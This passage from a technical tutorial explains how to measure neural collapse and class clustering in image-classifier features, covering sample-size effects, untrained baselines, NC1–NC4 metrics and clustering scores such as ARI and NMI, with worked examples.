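Feature length can also be informative. Rupa found that when a given type of network collapsed on a given dataset, the average feature length was nearly the same across training settings, with a standard deviation below 8% of the mean. Only the choice of activation function changed this average.

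### How many images and how many seeds

A covariance matrix records how features vary together, and for 512 features it has 131,328 distinct entries. A sample of n images gives a matrix of rank at most n − 1, so with 512 images or fewer, some directions appear to have no variation at all. Accurate estimates need many more. If the true variance is 1 in every direction, random-matrix theory predicts that the measured variances will spread out between (1 − √(512/n))² and (1 + √(512/n))²:

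| Images | Smallest measured variance | Largest measured variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 2.94 |
| 5,000 | 0.46 | 1.74 |
| 10,000 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| 50,000 | 0.81 | 1.21 |

About 5,000 images, or ten per dimension, is a sensible minimum for studying individual directions. Any method that inverts the matrix should use the whole training set if possible. Estimating the total variance takes far fewer images because errors in different directions largely cancel. But small samples add some false class structure. With 100 images per class, chance differences between the class means alone produce between-class variation of about 1% of the within-class variation.

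The size of the sampling error can change during training. *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Yadav, 2026) uses 2,000 images to estimate the effective dimension, which is the square of the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the squared variances. If features varied equally in all 512 directions, the true value would be 512, but a sample of 2,000 images would give about 408. For a trained ResNet-18, the paper reports an effective dimension of 4.1, where the sampling error would be negligible. When comparing training images with the 10,000 test images, it is safest to use 10,000 training images as well, so that both estimates have similar errors.

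Redrawing the images shows how much a result depends on the sample, but measuring how much it depends on the training run requires training several networks. *Diffusion Operator Geometry of Feedforward Representations* checks both for its main results, using three separately trained ResNet-18 networks and five balanced samples of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images per network. A new random seed should change the starting weights, the order of the images and the augmentation. Frankle and colleagues used five seeds, and Rupa mostly used three. If s is the standard deviation between runs, the 95% confidence interval for the mean is about ±2.5s with three seeds and ±1.2s with five.

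### What an untrained network already provides

The untrained baseline is the complete measurement at step 0, with the same images, normalization and classifier settings as at later checkpoints. The network's own predictions don't show whether the features contain information about the classes, because its head is random and its accuracy is close to 10% either way. A linear probe, which is a new linear classifier trained on the frozen features, can detect that information.

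Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019), in *A critical analysis of self-supervision*, trained linear probes on four layers of a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, once with random weights and once after ordinary training:

| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 57.8 | 55.5 | 54.2 | 47.3 |
| Trained weights | 66.5 | 70.1 | 72.4 | 75.9 |
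| Difference | 8.7 | 14.6 | 18.2 | 28.6 |

Training accounts for 28.6 of the 65.9 percentage points above 10% at the fourth layer, and only 8.7 of the 56.5 at the first. Without the first row, one might attribute all of these points to training.

Larger sets of random features can do better still. Xue and Roshan (2018), in *Image classification and retrieval with random depthwise signed convolutional neural networks*, reached 76.4% on CIFAR-10 with 100,000 random features and a linear classifier. This is not a fair baseline for ResNet-18's 512 features, and they found that an untrained ResNet-18 with a trained head did worse. *Learning from Randomly Initialized Neural Network Features* reports that random ResNet-18 features were much less useful with some standard initialization methods than with others. A published figure therefore cannot replace a measurement on the network under study.

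Xue and Roshan offer an intuitive explanation for why random weights work. A random filter divides all possible image patches into those that give a positive response and those that give a negative one, and similar patches usually fall on the same side. The average response over an image measures how much of the image lies on each side, regardless of where the patches are. Two photographs of ships on blue water contain many similar patches, so they get similar averages from most filters, even if the ships are in different places. The averages therefore help to tell ships from frogs without using any labels.

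The steps after the random weighting seem to be essential. *Learning from Randomly Initialized Neural Network Features* found that a purely linear random projection of the pixels was no better than the pixels themselves, while random features from every neural network it tried were better. The explanation also suggests a weakness, because in a picture of a ship, the water may contribute more to the features than the ship does. Xue and Roshan found that their network was indeed sensitive to background colour.

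Depth often reduces what a probe can recover from random features. Accuracy fell from layer to layer in the random network of Asano and colleagues, and a second random block lowered Xue and Roshan's accuracy from 76.4% to 70.1%. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) found near-chance performance on ImageNet once three or more layers were random. That result may reflect optimization more than the features, since the training loss failed to converge with three random layers. Asano and colleagues cite ImageNet probe accuracies of 14.1% to 17.1% for layers 2 to 5 of a random network, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

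A related experiment shows how useful random filters can be. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, froze all the random filters and the head of a ResNet-110 and trained only the scales and shifts in its batch-normalization layers, 0.48% of its parameters. The network reached 69.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with all its filters still random. It is not an untrained baseline, because the labels guided the scales and shifts throughout the network.

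Untrained networks score lower on measurements that do not involve training a classifier. In the two-class example from *Introduction to Computer Vision*, nearest-neighbour agreement was 12 percentage points above chance before training and 28 points above chance after it. *Invariant Information Clustering for Unsupervised Image Classification and Segmentation* (2018) reports that the groups from a random network matched the ten CIFAR-10 classes for 13.1% of images, even with the best pairing of groups and classes. K-means, which groups points around centres, reached 22.9%. The phrase "emerges during training" therefore describes clustering more accurately than it describes separability.

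A claim that class structure emerged during training can be too strong if it lacks a baseline from the untrained network. Pandolfo and colleagues describe their untrained network as having "no discernible semantic organization", based on one-dimensional drawings of the features. The drawings support the claim that there were no visible groups, but they cannot rule out class information that a linear probe would find. The paper gives no numerical baseline for that information.

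Yadav's training study follows 11 networks from six architecture families on CIFAR-10, but its first checkpoint is at the end of epoch 1. It finds that effective dimension early in training predicts final accuracy. Some of that relationship may exist before training. In *Learning from Randomly Initialized Neural Network Features*, architectures with better random features also tended to reach higher accuracy after training without augmentation. A checkpoint at step 0 would show how much of the early prediction comes from the architecture and how much from the first epoch of learning.

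## Measuring class separation with the labels known

Knowing the labels lets us split the variation in saved features into differences between images of the same class and differences between classes. Most measures of class separation compare the two, but in different ways, so a network can look collapsed by one measure and far from collapsed by another.

### Variation within and between classes

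Let h be an image's features, μ_c the mean of its class and μ_G the overall mean. For equally large classes, Papyan and colleagues define two covariance matrices:

Σ_W = average over all images of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ

Σ_B = average over all classes of (μ_c − μ_G)(μ_c − μ_G)ᵀ

For ResNet-18, both matrices are 512 × 512. The trace of a matrix, written tr, is the sum of its diagonal entries. The trace tr(Σ_W) is the mean squared distance from an image's features to the mean of its class, and tr(Σ_B) is the mean squared distance from a class mean to the overall mean. The two matrices add up to the covariance matrix of all the features.

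Suppose each image has a single feature, so the images are points on a line. Early in training, two images of class A lie at 1 and 3, and two of class B at −1 and −3. The class means are 2 and −2, and the overall mean is 0. Every image is 1 from its class mean and every class mean is 2 from the overall mean, so the within-class variance is 1, the between-class variance is 4, and the ratio of within-class to between-class variance is 0.25. Late in training, the images of A lie at 1.9 and 2.1, and those of B at −1.9 and −2.1. The class means have not moved, but each image is now 0.1 from its class mean, so the within-class variance is 0.01 and the ratio is 0.0025.

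Researchers use a ratio because the size of the features can change greatly during training. In a fully connected network that Rupa trained on handwritten digits, the average feature length fell from about 27 at epoch 10 to 1.06 when the network met the criterion for collapse. Dividing all features by 25 divides both variances by 625, so tr(Σ_W) would have fallen sharply even if the arrangement of the features had stayed the same, but the ratio would not have changed. Plotting both traces alongside the ratio shows whether the classes tightened or moved apart.

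### The four properties of neural collapse

Papyan and colleagues describe collapse as four properties, each with a measure that falls towards zero:

| Property | Meaning | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| NC1 | Images of a class have the same features | Within-class variation relative to between-class variation |
| NC2 | The centred class means form a simplex | Differences in the means' lengths, and gaps between their cosines and −1/(C−1) |
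| NC3 | The head's weights for each class point in the same direction as its centred mean | Distance between the weights and the means after rescaling |
| NC4 | The head picks the class with the nearest mean | Share of images for which the head and the nearest mean disagree |

Measuring NC2 takes more than one number because class means can be equally long without being equally far apart. With ten classes, a cosine well above −1/9 between the centred means for cats and dogs would mean the two are closer than in a simplex. An average over all 45 pairs could hide this, so it helps to save the full table of cosines. With two classes of equal size, the centred means are always exact opposites, so NC2 holds at both times in the example on the line and provides no information there.

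Papers also condense NC2 into a single number in different ways. Rupa averages the gaps between the cosines and their target. *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (Gawade, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) squares the gaps, sums them over all ordered pairs of classes and takes the square root. If the average gap among ten classes is 0.1, Rupa's number is 0.1 and the other is at least about 0.95.

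For NC3, Papyan and colleagues rescale the matrix of head weights and the matrix of centred class means to length 1, then take the squared distance between them. This equals 2 minus twice their inner product, so it is about 2 for unrelated matrices, or 1.41 without the square. Training should start near this value because the head is initially random. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports final NC3 values and their percentage change since the start of training, which imply starting values of about 1.4.

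NC4 checks whether the head and the nearest class mean predict the same label, even if that label is wrong, so they agree if both label a frog "deer". Papyan and colleagues compute it on test images, using class means from the training images. Zhao and colleagues found that NC4 held whenever training accuracy approached 100%, whether or not the other properties held, and left it out of their main results. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) also omits it, treating it as a consequence for the network's behaviour rather than a measurement of geometry. The paper splits the other three properties into eight numbers.

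The four properties are not independent pieces of evidence. Papyan and colleagues proved that if NC1 and NC2 hold exactly and the head is the best one for those features, NC3 and NC4 follow. The best head's weights are then proportional to the centred means, and the predicted class is the one with the largest inner product ⟨μ_c − μ_G, h − μ_G⟩. The squared distance from h to a class mean is

‖h − μ_c‖² = ‖h − μ_G‖² − 2⟨μ_c − μ_G, h − μ_G⟩ + ‖μ_c − μ_G‖².

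The first term on the right is the same for every class, and the last term is too because the class means have equal length. The nearest mean is therefore the one with the largest inner product.

A network's own head may not be the best one for its features. In one of Zhao and colleagues' runs, NC1 reached 0.01 and NC2 reached 0.14, the lowest NC2 in that comparison, while NC3 remained at 0.49. The features had come close to a simplex, but the head's weights had not aligned with it.

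### Two versions of NC1

Papyan and colleagues measure NC1 as

tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C,

where Σ_B† is the pseudoinverse of Σ_B. *Topological Neural Collapse*, Zhao and colleagues and *Comparing Classification and Feature Learning by Analyzing Their Loss Functions* (2026) use this version too. Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse*, argued for a simpler one that is easier to analyse mathematically, the trace ratio

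tr(Σ_W)/tr(Σ_B).

Rupa and Gawade and colleagues use the trace ratio. All of these papers call their measure NC1, or something very close to it.

The pseudoinverse is necessary because ten centred class means span at most nine directions. Σ_B is zero in the other 503 directions of ResNet-18's feature space, so it has no inverse. The pseudoinverse inverts Σ_B within the nine directions and is zero everywhere else. In effect, the calculation divides the within-class variance by the between-class variance in each of the nine directions, adds up the results and divides by ten. Variation outside the nine directions doesn't affect the result. A direction in which the class means differ only slightly can have a large effect, because the between-class variance it divides by is small.

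The trace ratio includes variation in all 512 directions, and large differences between classes can outweigh small ones. Two artificial datasets show how much the versions can differ.

In the first dataset, ten class means form a simplex in 512 dimensions, and each class is spread equally in every direction. The squared distance between any two means is twice the total within-class variance. Only 1/512 of a class's variance lies along the line between two means, so the classes are far from overlapping.

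The second dataset has two features and three classes. The truck mean is at (30, 0), the cat mean at (−15, 3) and the dog mean at (−15, −3), and the points in each class are normally distributed around its mean with a variance of 6 in both directions. Trucks are far from the other two classes, but cats and dogs overlap, and about 11% of the points in each of these two classes are closer to the other class's mean.

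| | Trace ratio | Pseudoinverse version | Nearest-mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten classes, even spread | 1.11 | 0.018 | 100% |
| Trucks, cats and dogs | 0.026 | 0.34 | 93% |

With a threshold of 0.05 on the trace ratio, the overlapping cats and dogs would count as collapsed and the ten well-separated classes would not. The same threshold on the pseudoinverse version would give the opposite results. One paper's threshold therefore cannot be applied to another paper's NC1 without checking that both use the same formula. Both versions are computed from the same two matrices, so there is little reason to report only one.

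The two versions of the measure are more likely to match in their direction of change. Both fell as Tirer and colleagues built up a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 one hidden layer at a time, keeping the earlier layers fixed.

The false class structure that small samples add also lowers NC1, mainly early in training. For normally distributed classes with equal spread, a formula from Gawade and colleagues gives a trace ratio of

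(n − 1)/(ns + 1 − 1/C),

where n is the number of images per class and s is the true between-class variation divided by the true within-class variation. If the true trace ratio is 20, ten classes with 100 images each would give 16.8, and 5,000 images each would give 19.9.

### Silhouettes, nearest means and neighbours

Other measures work with individual images instead of covariance matrices. The silhouette compares an image's distance to its own class with its distance to the closest other class. Let a be the mean distance to the other images of its own class. For every other class, compute the mean distance to that class's images, and let b be the smallest of these. The silhouette is

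(b − a)/max(a, b).

An image's silhouette is close to 1 if the image is deep inside a compact, isolated class, 0 if it is on the border, and negative if it is closer to another class than to its own. The groups here are the labelled classes, though researchers often compute silhouettes for clusters that an algorithm has found.

In the early arrangement on the line, the image at 1 is 2 away from the other A image, so a is 2. It is 2 and 4 away from the B images, so b is their average, 3, and the silhouette is 0.33. For the image at 3, a is 2, b is 5 and the silhouette is 0.6. The B images have the same two silhouettes, so the mean over all four images is 0.47. In the late arrangement, the mean is 0.95.

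Nearest-class-mean accuracy is the share of images that are closer to their own class mean than to any other. Unlike NC4, it uses the correct labels. For held-out images, the means should come from the training images. The neighbour-label share is the proportion of an image's nearest neighbours that have its label, averaged over all images. With ten classes of equal size, it would be about 10% if the features were unrelated to the labels.

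| Measure for the points on the line | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Trace ratio | 0.25 | 0.0025 |
| Pseudoinverse version of NC1 | 0.125 | 0.00125 |
| Mean silhouette | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| Nearest-class-mean accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Nearest neighbour has the same label | 75% | 100% |

The early neighbour figure depends on how ties are broken. The image at 1 is equally far from 3 and −1, and the image at −1 has a similar tie, so choosing at random gives 75% on average.

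Nearest-class-mean accuracy reached its maximum before the classes tightened, so it cannot show that tightening. It is more useful early in training, when many images are still closer to another class's mean than to their own. It also requires no additional training and has no settings to choose.

The neighbour-label share is useful when a class consists of separate groups. Suppose that half of class A lies near −4, the other half near 4, and all of class B near 0. Both class means are 0, so the between-class variation is zero and the nearest mean can't predict the label. Yet almost every image's neighbours share its label. Something similar could happen in a network trained on merged classes, such as deer and trucks labelled as one class. The number of neighbours, perhaps ten, should stay the same at every checkpoint, and the distances should come from all 512 features, not a two-dimensional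 plot.

Silhouettes are harder to interpret in many dimensions because they can be low even when classes are well separated. In the artificial dataset with ten evenly spread classes, the midpoint between two class means is 16 standard deviations from either mean, so practically no image is closer to the wrong one. The mean silhouette is still only about 0.29, which would usually suggest weak grouping. It is low because small differences in 512 directions add up to a large distance between any two images, even in the same class. Changes between checkpoints are therefore more informative than a fixed threshold for a good silhouette. The calculation also requires the distance between every pair of images, which means about 50 million distances for 10,000 images and 1.25 billion for 50,000.

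### What the founding study measured

Papyan and colleagues trained VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks on seven datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet. They used cross-entropy without data augmentation and trained for 350 epochs, or 300 on ImageNet. For each of the 21 combinations of architecture and dataset, they trained one network at each of 25 learning rates (10 on ImageNet), 480 in all, and kept the network with the lowest test error at the last epoch. They defined the terminal phase as starting at 99.9% training accuracy, or 99.6% on ImageNet, because mislabelled images can prevent a network from reaching 100%.

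The class means became more equal in length, and the cosines between them approached −1/(C−1). The head's weights aligned with the means, and NC1 fell. These changes continued well into the terminal phase of training.

Test accuracy rose over the same period in 18 of the 21 combinations, and the median change across all 21 was 0.35 percentage points. ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 gained 0.72 points, which is 72 more correct images out of 10,000. Accuracy fell for ResNet-152 on ImageNet (from 65.41% to 64.45%), DenseNet-201 on ImageNet (from 65.04% to 62.38%) and DenseNet on CIFAR-100.

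This is fairly weak evidence that collapse itself improves accuracy. Choosing each network by its test error at the last epoch favours runs that happened to end well. The learning rate also fell during training, which could have raised accuracy even without collapse. The evidence that collapse occurs is much stronger, because collapse appeared in different kinds of network and on datasets of very different difficulty.

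The study also measured how much an image's pixels had to change to alter the network's prediction. Networks generally became more robust to such changes between reaching zero training error and the last epoch. The mean improvement was about ten times the median, so a few combinations probably account for much of the mean.

### Measures that disagree about the same features

Effective dimension does not use the labels. Yadav tracked it in 11 CIFAR-10 networks for 50 epochs. Final accuracy ranged from 84.0% for a small MobileNet with an effective dimension of 1.9 to 95.3% for a DenseNet with an effective dimension of 4.2. Effective dimension explained less than 30% of the differences in final accuracy between the networks at epoch 10, but more than 70% from epoch 30 onward.

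Under full collapse with ten equal-sized classes, each image's features equal its class mean, and the means form a simplex. The variance is then equal in nine directions and zero elsewhere, so the effective dimension is 9² / 9 = 9. Yadav's ResNet-18 reached 94.4% accuracy with an effective dimension of only 4.1, so its features were not close to a simplex on the images measured. Some directions had much more variance than others, as would happen if the features separated broad groups, such as animals and vehicles, more widely than the classes within them.

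Yadav trained another ResNet-18 for a separate experiment. Its effective dimension was 9.8, much closer to the simplex value than the first ResNet-18's, but its accuracy was only 86.8%. The ResNet-18 with the higher effective dimension was thus the less accurate of the two, contrary to the trend among the 11 networks. Adding random noise to the second network's features raised its effective dimension to 229 and lowered its accuracy by 1.5 percentage points.

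Effective dimension can rise because the classes spread out in more directions or because images within each class do. Without the labels, we can't tell which happened. A further experiment on the second ResNet-18 came closer to separating the two. Yadav kept only the directions with the most variance. With nine directions, accuracy fell by at most 0.15 percentage points, but with eight it fell by about 3. The differences between ten class means span at most nine directions, so we would expect this result if the classifier depended mainly on those differences.

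Measures can also disagree when both use the labels. *Topological Neural Collapse* examines fully connected networks with six hidden layers of 4,096 units, trained with squared error. For each class, the method calculates the correlation between every pair of units across the class's images. It keeps the strongest set of links that joins all the units without forming a loop. It then compares the strengths of these links between two random halves of the class. A larger difference between the halves means the correlations are less consistent within the class.

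On CIFAR-10, NC1 in the last hidden layer fell from 21.3 at the start to 0.034 in the terminal phase. Over the same period, the difference between the halves grew 61-fold, and its ratio to the difference between classes rose from 0.03 to 0.63.

These results are compatible because NC1 measures how much variation is left, and a correlation does not depend on that amount. If the deviations of two units from their class means shrink a hundredfold, NC1 falls but the correlation between the units stays the same. Once most of the variation has gone, small irregularities may make up more of what remains, which could make the pattern of correlations less consistent. The paper does not test this explanation.

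By the terminal phase, about 24% of the units in the last hidden layer were silent for a typical CIFAR-10 class, meaning they output zero for every image in it. About half of the units were silent for some classes and active for others. A silent unit's output doesn't vary within the class, so its correlations are undefined. The method sets them to zero, which inflates the differences between classes. The difference between halves still grew 47-fold when the analysis excluded units that were silent for at least a fifth of the classes.

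It is unclear whether ResNet-18 would behave the same way. Each of its penultimate-layer features is a channel's average over 16 positions, so it is zero only if the channel is zero at all 16. An easy check is to count the features that are zero for every image of a class.

### Why the measures stop above zero

Collapse is a limit that no finite training run reaches. Tirer and colleagues attribute part of the remaining within-class variation to the earlier layers, because the last layers can remove only some of the variation in the features they receive.

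To study this, they took an unconstrained-features model with squared error and added a penalty on the distance between the final features and a fixed set of earlier ones. The strength of this penalty, β, represents how little the last layers can change their input. When the earlier features are nearly collapsed and β is large, a deviation in one class's earlier features reappears in its final features, multiplied by a factor between

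1 − (1/β)√(λ_H/λ_W) and 1,

where λ_H and λ_W are the strengths of weight decay on the features and the head. As β increases, the lower limit approaches 1 and the last layers remove less. The deviations with a factor of exactly 1 do not affect within-class variation. This may explain why NC1 commonly levels off at lower values than NC2.

A flat curve can also mean that training has become very slow. Two tenfold cuts in the learning rate make weight decay act a hundred times more slowly, so NC1 could look constant for the rest of a 350-epoch run while still falling.

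There is no agreed trace ratio at which a network counts as collapsed. Rupa used the usual threshold of 0.01 for some networks and 0.05 for those whose trace ratios levelled off between 0.03 and 0.08. At 0.01, networks with the ReLU activation function had an average feature length of 1.08, well below the lengths Rupa measured for other activation functions at 0.05. When Rupa used 0.05 for ReLU as well, its average length was 1.81 and most of the apparent difference disappeared.

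The square root of the trace ratio is easier to picture. At a trace ratio of 0.01, a typical image is 10% as far from its class mean as the class means are from the overall mean. At a ratio of 0.05, the figure is 22%.

Zhao and colleagues suggest instead judging collapse by comparing a network's values with its own starting values and with the lowest values from similar runs. This is sensible, but a large percentage fall in NC1 alone is not enough to show collapse. When they trained a ResNet-9 on images of clothing with six optimizers, NC1 fell by more than 95% every time, but in one run NC2 rose by 44% and NC3 barely changed.

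They also propose a simple check that can rule out collapse. The centred class means add up to zero, so in a collapsed network the head's weight vectors must too. If their sum grows during training, NC2 and NC3 cannot both be developing. A shrinking sum proves much less, because under ordinary gradient descent weight decay reduces the sum to zero whether or not the features collapse. The gradient of cross-entropy never changes the sum, since the probabilities always add up to 1.

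If NC1 falls from 7 to 0.05 and then levels off, within-class variation has become much smaller relative to between-class variation on the images measured. A researcher can say that the network moved towards neural collapse only if NC2 and NC3 also fall well below their untrained values. The plateau does not show whether NC1 would reach zero with more training.

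## Finding clusters without the labels

NC1 and the other measures of class separation group the features by label, so they always use ten groups, even if the features form two or thirty. A clustering algorithm finds groups from the features alone, and the labels are used only to score the result.

### K-means, Ward and density peaks

Suppose six images have one feature each, with values 0, 1, 10, 11, 20 and 21. K-means divides them into a chosen number of clusters, k:

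1. Pick k starting centres, usually k images chosen at random.
2. Assign every image to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the mean of its images.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no image changes cluster.

No step of k-means can increase the sum of squared distances from the images to their centres. If the clusters were exactly the classes, this sum divided by the number of images would be tr(Σ_W). With k = 3 and starting centres at 0, 10 and 20, k-means finds the three pairs {0, 1}, {10, 11} and {20, 21}, and the sum is 1.5. With starting centres at 0, 1 and 11, it stops with clusters {0}, {1} and {10, 11, 20, 21} and a sum of 101. The usual remedy is to run k-means from many random starts and keep the result with the lowest sum.

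K-means assigns each point to the nearest centre, so it works best on round clusters of similar width. It can split a long cluster in half, or assign points at the edge of a wide cluster to a narrow neighbour. Fully collapsed features suit it perfectly, so part of a rise in k-means scores during training may come from changes in the shape of the classes rather than the distance between them.

Ward clustering starts with every image as its own cluster. At each step it merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the same sum of squares. For clusters A and B, with n_A and n_B images and means μ_A and μ_B, a merger adds

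(n_A n_B / (n_A + n_B)) ‖μ_A − μ_B‖².

In the example, the first three mergers form the pairs and add 0.5 each, and the fourth adds 100. Ward clustering has no random start, and its mergers form a tree that can be cut to give any number of clusters from one to six. Like k-means, it favours compact clusters. The multiplier grows with cluster size, so small clusters tend to merge first and the final sizes tend to be similar. Ward clustering never undoes a merger, so early mistakes remain.

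Density-peak clustering looks for crowded regions with emptier space between them. Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, used this version:

1. Estimate the density around each image from the distance to its 30th nearest neighbour. A shorter distance means a higher density.
2. Mark an image as a peak if it is denser than all 30 of its neighbours and is not itself among the 30 neighbours of a denser image.
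3. Put every other image in the same cluster as its nearest neighbour of higher density.
4. Find the densest point on the border between two clusters, called the saddle point. If a peak is not clearly denser than the saddle point, merge the two clusters.

A confidence setting, Z, determines how much denser a peak must be than the saddle point. With 30 neighbours and Z = 1.6, the formula requires the peak to be about 3.2 times as dense. The clusters can have any shape, and their number isn't fixed in advance. But classes with no gap between them form one cluster, even if they are separable.

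### How many clusters to ask for

K-means requires a choice of k, and Ward's method requires a choice of where to cut the tree. For testing whether the ten CIFAR-10 classes appear as ten groups, k = 10 is the natural choice, and using it at every checkpoint keeps the scores comparable. To estimate how many groups there are, one can try a range of values, perhaps 2 to 30, and look for the highest mean silhouette or a jump in Ward's merging criterion, such as the jump from 0.5 to 100 above.

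Using the silhouette to choose the number of clusters can give a number close to the number of classes. In *CAESAR* (2026), a silhouette-based method chose 9 clusters for CIFAR-10, 8 for another ten-class dataset and 21 for the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100. The features came from a large pretrained model, not from a classifier trained on these labels. Even when the number is nearly correct, the clusters may not match the classes well. The nine CIFAR-10 clusters had an adjusted Rand index of only 0.54, where 1 is a perfect match.

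### Scoring the match between clusters and classes

All the common scores start from a contingency table, which counts the images of each class in each cluster. Suppose a clustering algorithm divides four frogs and four trucks like this:

| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Frogs | 3 | 1 |
| Trucks | 1 | 3 |

Purity is the share of images whose class is the most common one in their cluster. Here it is 6/8, or 0.75.

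Mutual information measures how much knowing an image's cluster reduces uncertainty about its class. Entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, measures this uncertainty. It is 1 bit for two equally common classes and 0.81 bits within either cluster, where the classes are split 3 to 1. The mutual information is the difference, 0.19 bits. Normalized mutual information (NMI) divides this by the average of the class and cluster entropies. Both are 1 bit, so NMI is 0.19.

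The adjusted Rand index (ARI) counts pairs of images. Of the 28 pairs among eight images, 12 share a class, 12 share a cluster and 6 share both. If the images were shuffled at random between clusters of the same sizes, the expected number sharing both would be 12 × 12 / 28, or 5.14. The index is

(observed − expected) / (maximum − expected) = (6 − 5.14) / (12 − 5.14) = 0.125,

where the maximum is the average of the number of same-class pairs and the number of same-cluster pairs. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) makes the same correction to mutual information. Using the formulas in Romano, Nguyen and colleagues (2015), *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures*, random shuffling gives 0.115 bits on average, so AMI is (0.189 − 0.115) / (1 − 0.115), or 0.08.

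Purity looks high because it isn't corrected for chance. Of the 70 ways to choose the four images in cluster 1, 34 give a purity of at least 0.75, and the average over all 70 is 0.63. NMI is much lower than purity because a 3-to-1 majority still leaves most of the uncertainty about the class. The ARI is low because the clusters contain less than one more same-class pair than random clusters would on average.

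The gap is smaller for 8,000 images in the same proportions, so part of it comes from the tiny sample. The last column of the table gives the scores when each of the eight images has its own cluster.

| Score | 8 images, 3+1 and 1+3 | 8,000 images, same proportions | 8 images, 8 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| NMI | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| ARI | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0 |
| AMI | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0 |

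Both adjusted scores average 0 for random clusters and reach 1 for a perfect match. They can also be negative. If each cluster held two frogs and two trucks, the ARI would be −0.17. Romano and colleagues recommend the ARI when the true groups are large and equal in size, as in CIFAR-10, and the AMI when they are unequal and some are small.

The standard correction for chance keeps the cluster sizes fixed and shuffles the images among them, but an algorithm run on unstructured data could well produce other sizes. Lippitt, Bedrick and Carlson (2026) stress in *Adjusted Similarity Measures and a Violation of Expectations* that a different model of chance can change what an adjusted score means.

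### Too many clusters and too few

According to its documentation, scikit-learn's *normalized_mutual_info_score*, a standard implementation of NMI, is not adjusted for chance. Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, identify two biases. Plain mutual information gives higher scores to clusterings with too many groups. It reaches its highest possible value when every object has its own group, although such a grouping contains no information about the classes. The normalization adds a second bias because the divisor depends on the clusters as well as on the classes. NMI can therefore rank two clusterings in the opposite order from mutual information.

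The two biases partly cancel. Single-image clusters have high entropy, which is why their NMI in the table is 0.50 instead of 1, but 0.50 is still far too high. Jerdee and colleagues tested the consequences using artificial networks with known communities. Under some conditions, one algorithm found far too many communities but still had the highest NMI. An algorithm that found fewer communities scored higher on their own measure, which subtracts the information needed to describe the contingency table and divides by the entropy of the true classes alone. AMI gave fairly similar results to the new measure in these tests, so it seems adequate for most work on image features.

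*CAESAR* compares clustering methods on news articles, and one method's scores look like a case of this bias. It scored 0.34 on NMI but 0.08 on ARI. The best one-to-one pairing of its clusters with the four topics covered 4.5% of the articles, which is possible only if it produced more than 20 clusters.

With 10,000 images in ten clusters, chance adds only about 0.002 to NMI, so the bias hardly matters. It is more of a problem for small samples and for algorithms that find a different number of clusters at each checkpoint, since NMI could then rise during training just because the number of clusters rose.

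The adjusted scores have a weakness too, since they can be nearly equal for opposite errors. If an algorithm splits each of ten equal classes into two equal clusters, the ARI is 0.64. If it instead merges the ten classes in pairs, the ARI is 0.62. Tiffeau-Mayer (2026), in *External Clustering Validation by the Homogeneity-Parsimony Trade-Off*, therefore proposes two scores, one for mixing classes and one for splitting them. Purity and inverse purity are a simple version of such a pair. Inverse purity is the share of images that lie in the main cluster of their own class. Splitting gives a purity of 1 and an inverse purity of 0.5, and merging gives the reverse.

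Researchers should not use any of these scores to choose the number of clusters, because that would bring the labels back in. Klede, Altstidl and colleagues also note that the ARI and AMI are biased when used to choose between clusterings.

### Looking for subclasses

Clustering can also find groups finer than the training labels. In *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, Nguyen and Kornblith (2023) trained ResNet-50 and VGG-16, an older convolutional network, on ImageNet photographs labelled only with superclasses, such as "bird" or "furniture". Each superclass contained four subclasses. They then applied Ward clustering to held-out images within each superclass and compared the clusters with the subclasses. Scaling the feature vectors to length 1 before clustering improved the match.

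They chose Ward clustering after a trial on the penultimate-layer features of VGG-16. On a dataset with 13 superclasses, Ward clustering and k-means both reached a purity of 0.368. Single linkage, which merges the two clusters that contain the closest pair of images, reached 0.268. Even the better figure is modest, because ImageNet has 50 validation images per class and the purity of four random clusters of 50 images would average about 0.31.

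Nguyen and Kornblith next assigned the subclasses to superclasses at random, so that a single label could cover unrelated things. AMI rose substantially in both networks. They suggest that a network can recognize similar subclasses by what they have in common, but has to learn separate features for subclasses with nothing in common. This agrees with *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, in which a ResNet-18's features still showed a finer grouping when deer and trucks shared a label.

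However, the shuffled version is also an easier clustering task, because a bird and a chair are easier to tell apart than two birds, with or without training. The improvement tended to be largest near the end of the network, which suggests that training contributed. Running the same test on untrained networks would measure how much. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025) uses AMI to compare Ward clusters with categories rated by people, and includes ten untrained networks for each of three architectures as a baseline.

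Over 400 epochs of training on the natural hierarchy, AMI fluctuated in most layers of VGG-16. With the shuffled hierarchy, most layers were steady after epoch 100, and only the last few fully connected layers kept improving. Because of the fluctuation on the natural hierarchy, a subclass score from one late checkpoint could be unusually high or low. It would be worth repeating the experiment on a ResNet before applying the result to its penultimate layer.

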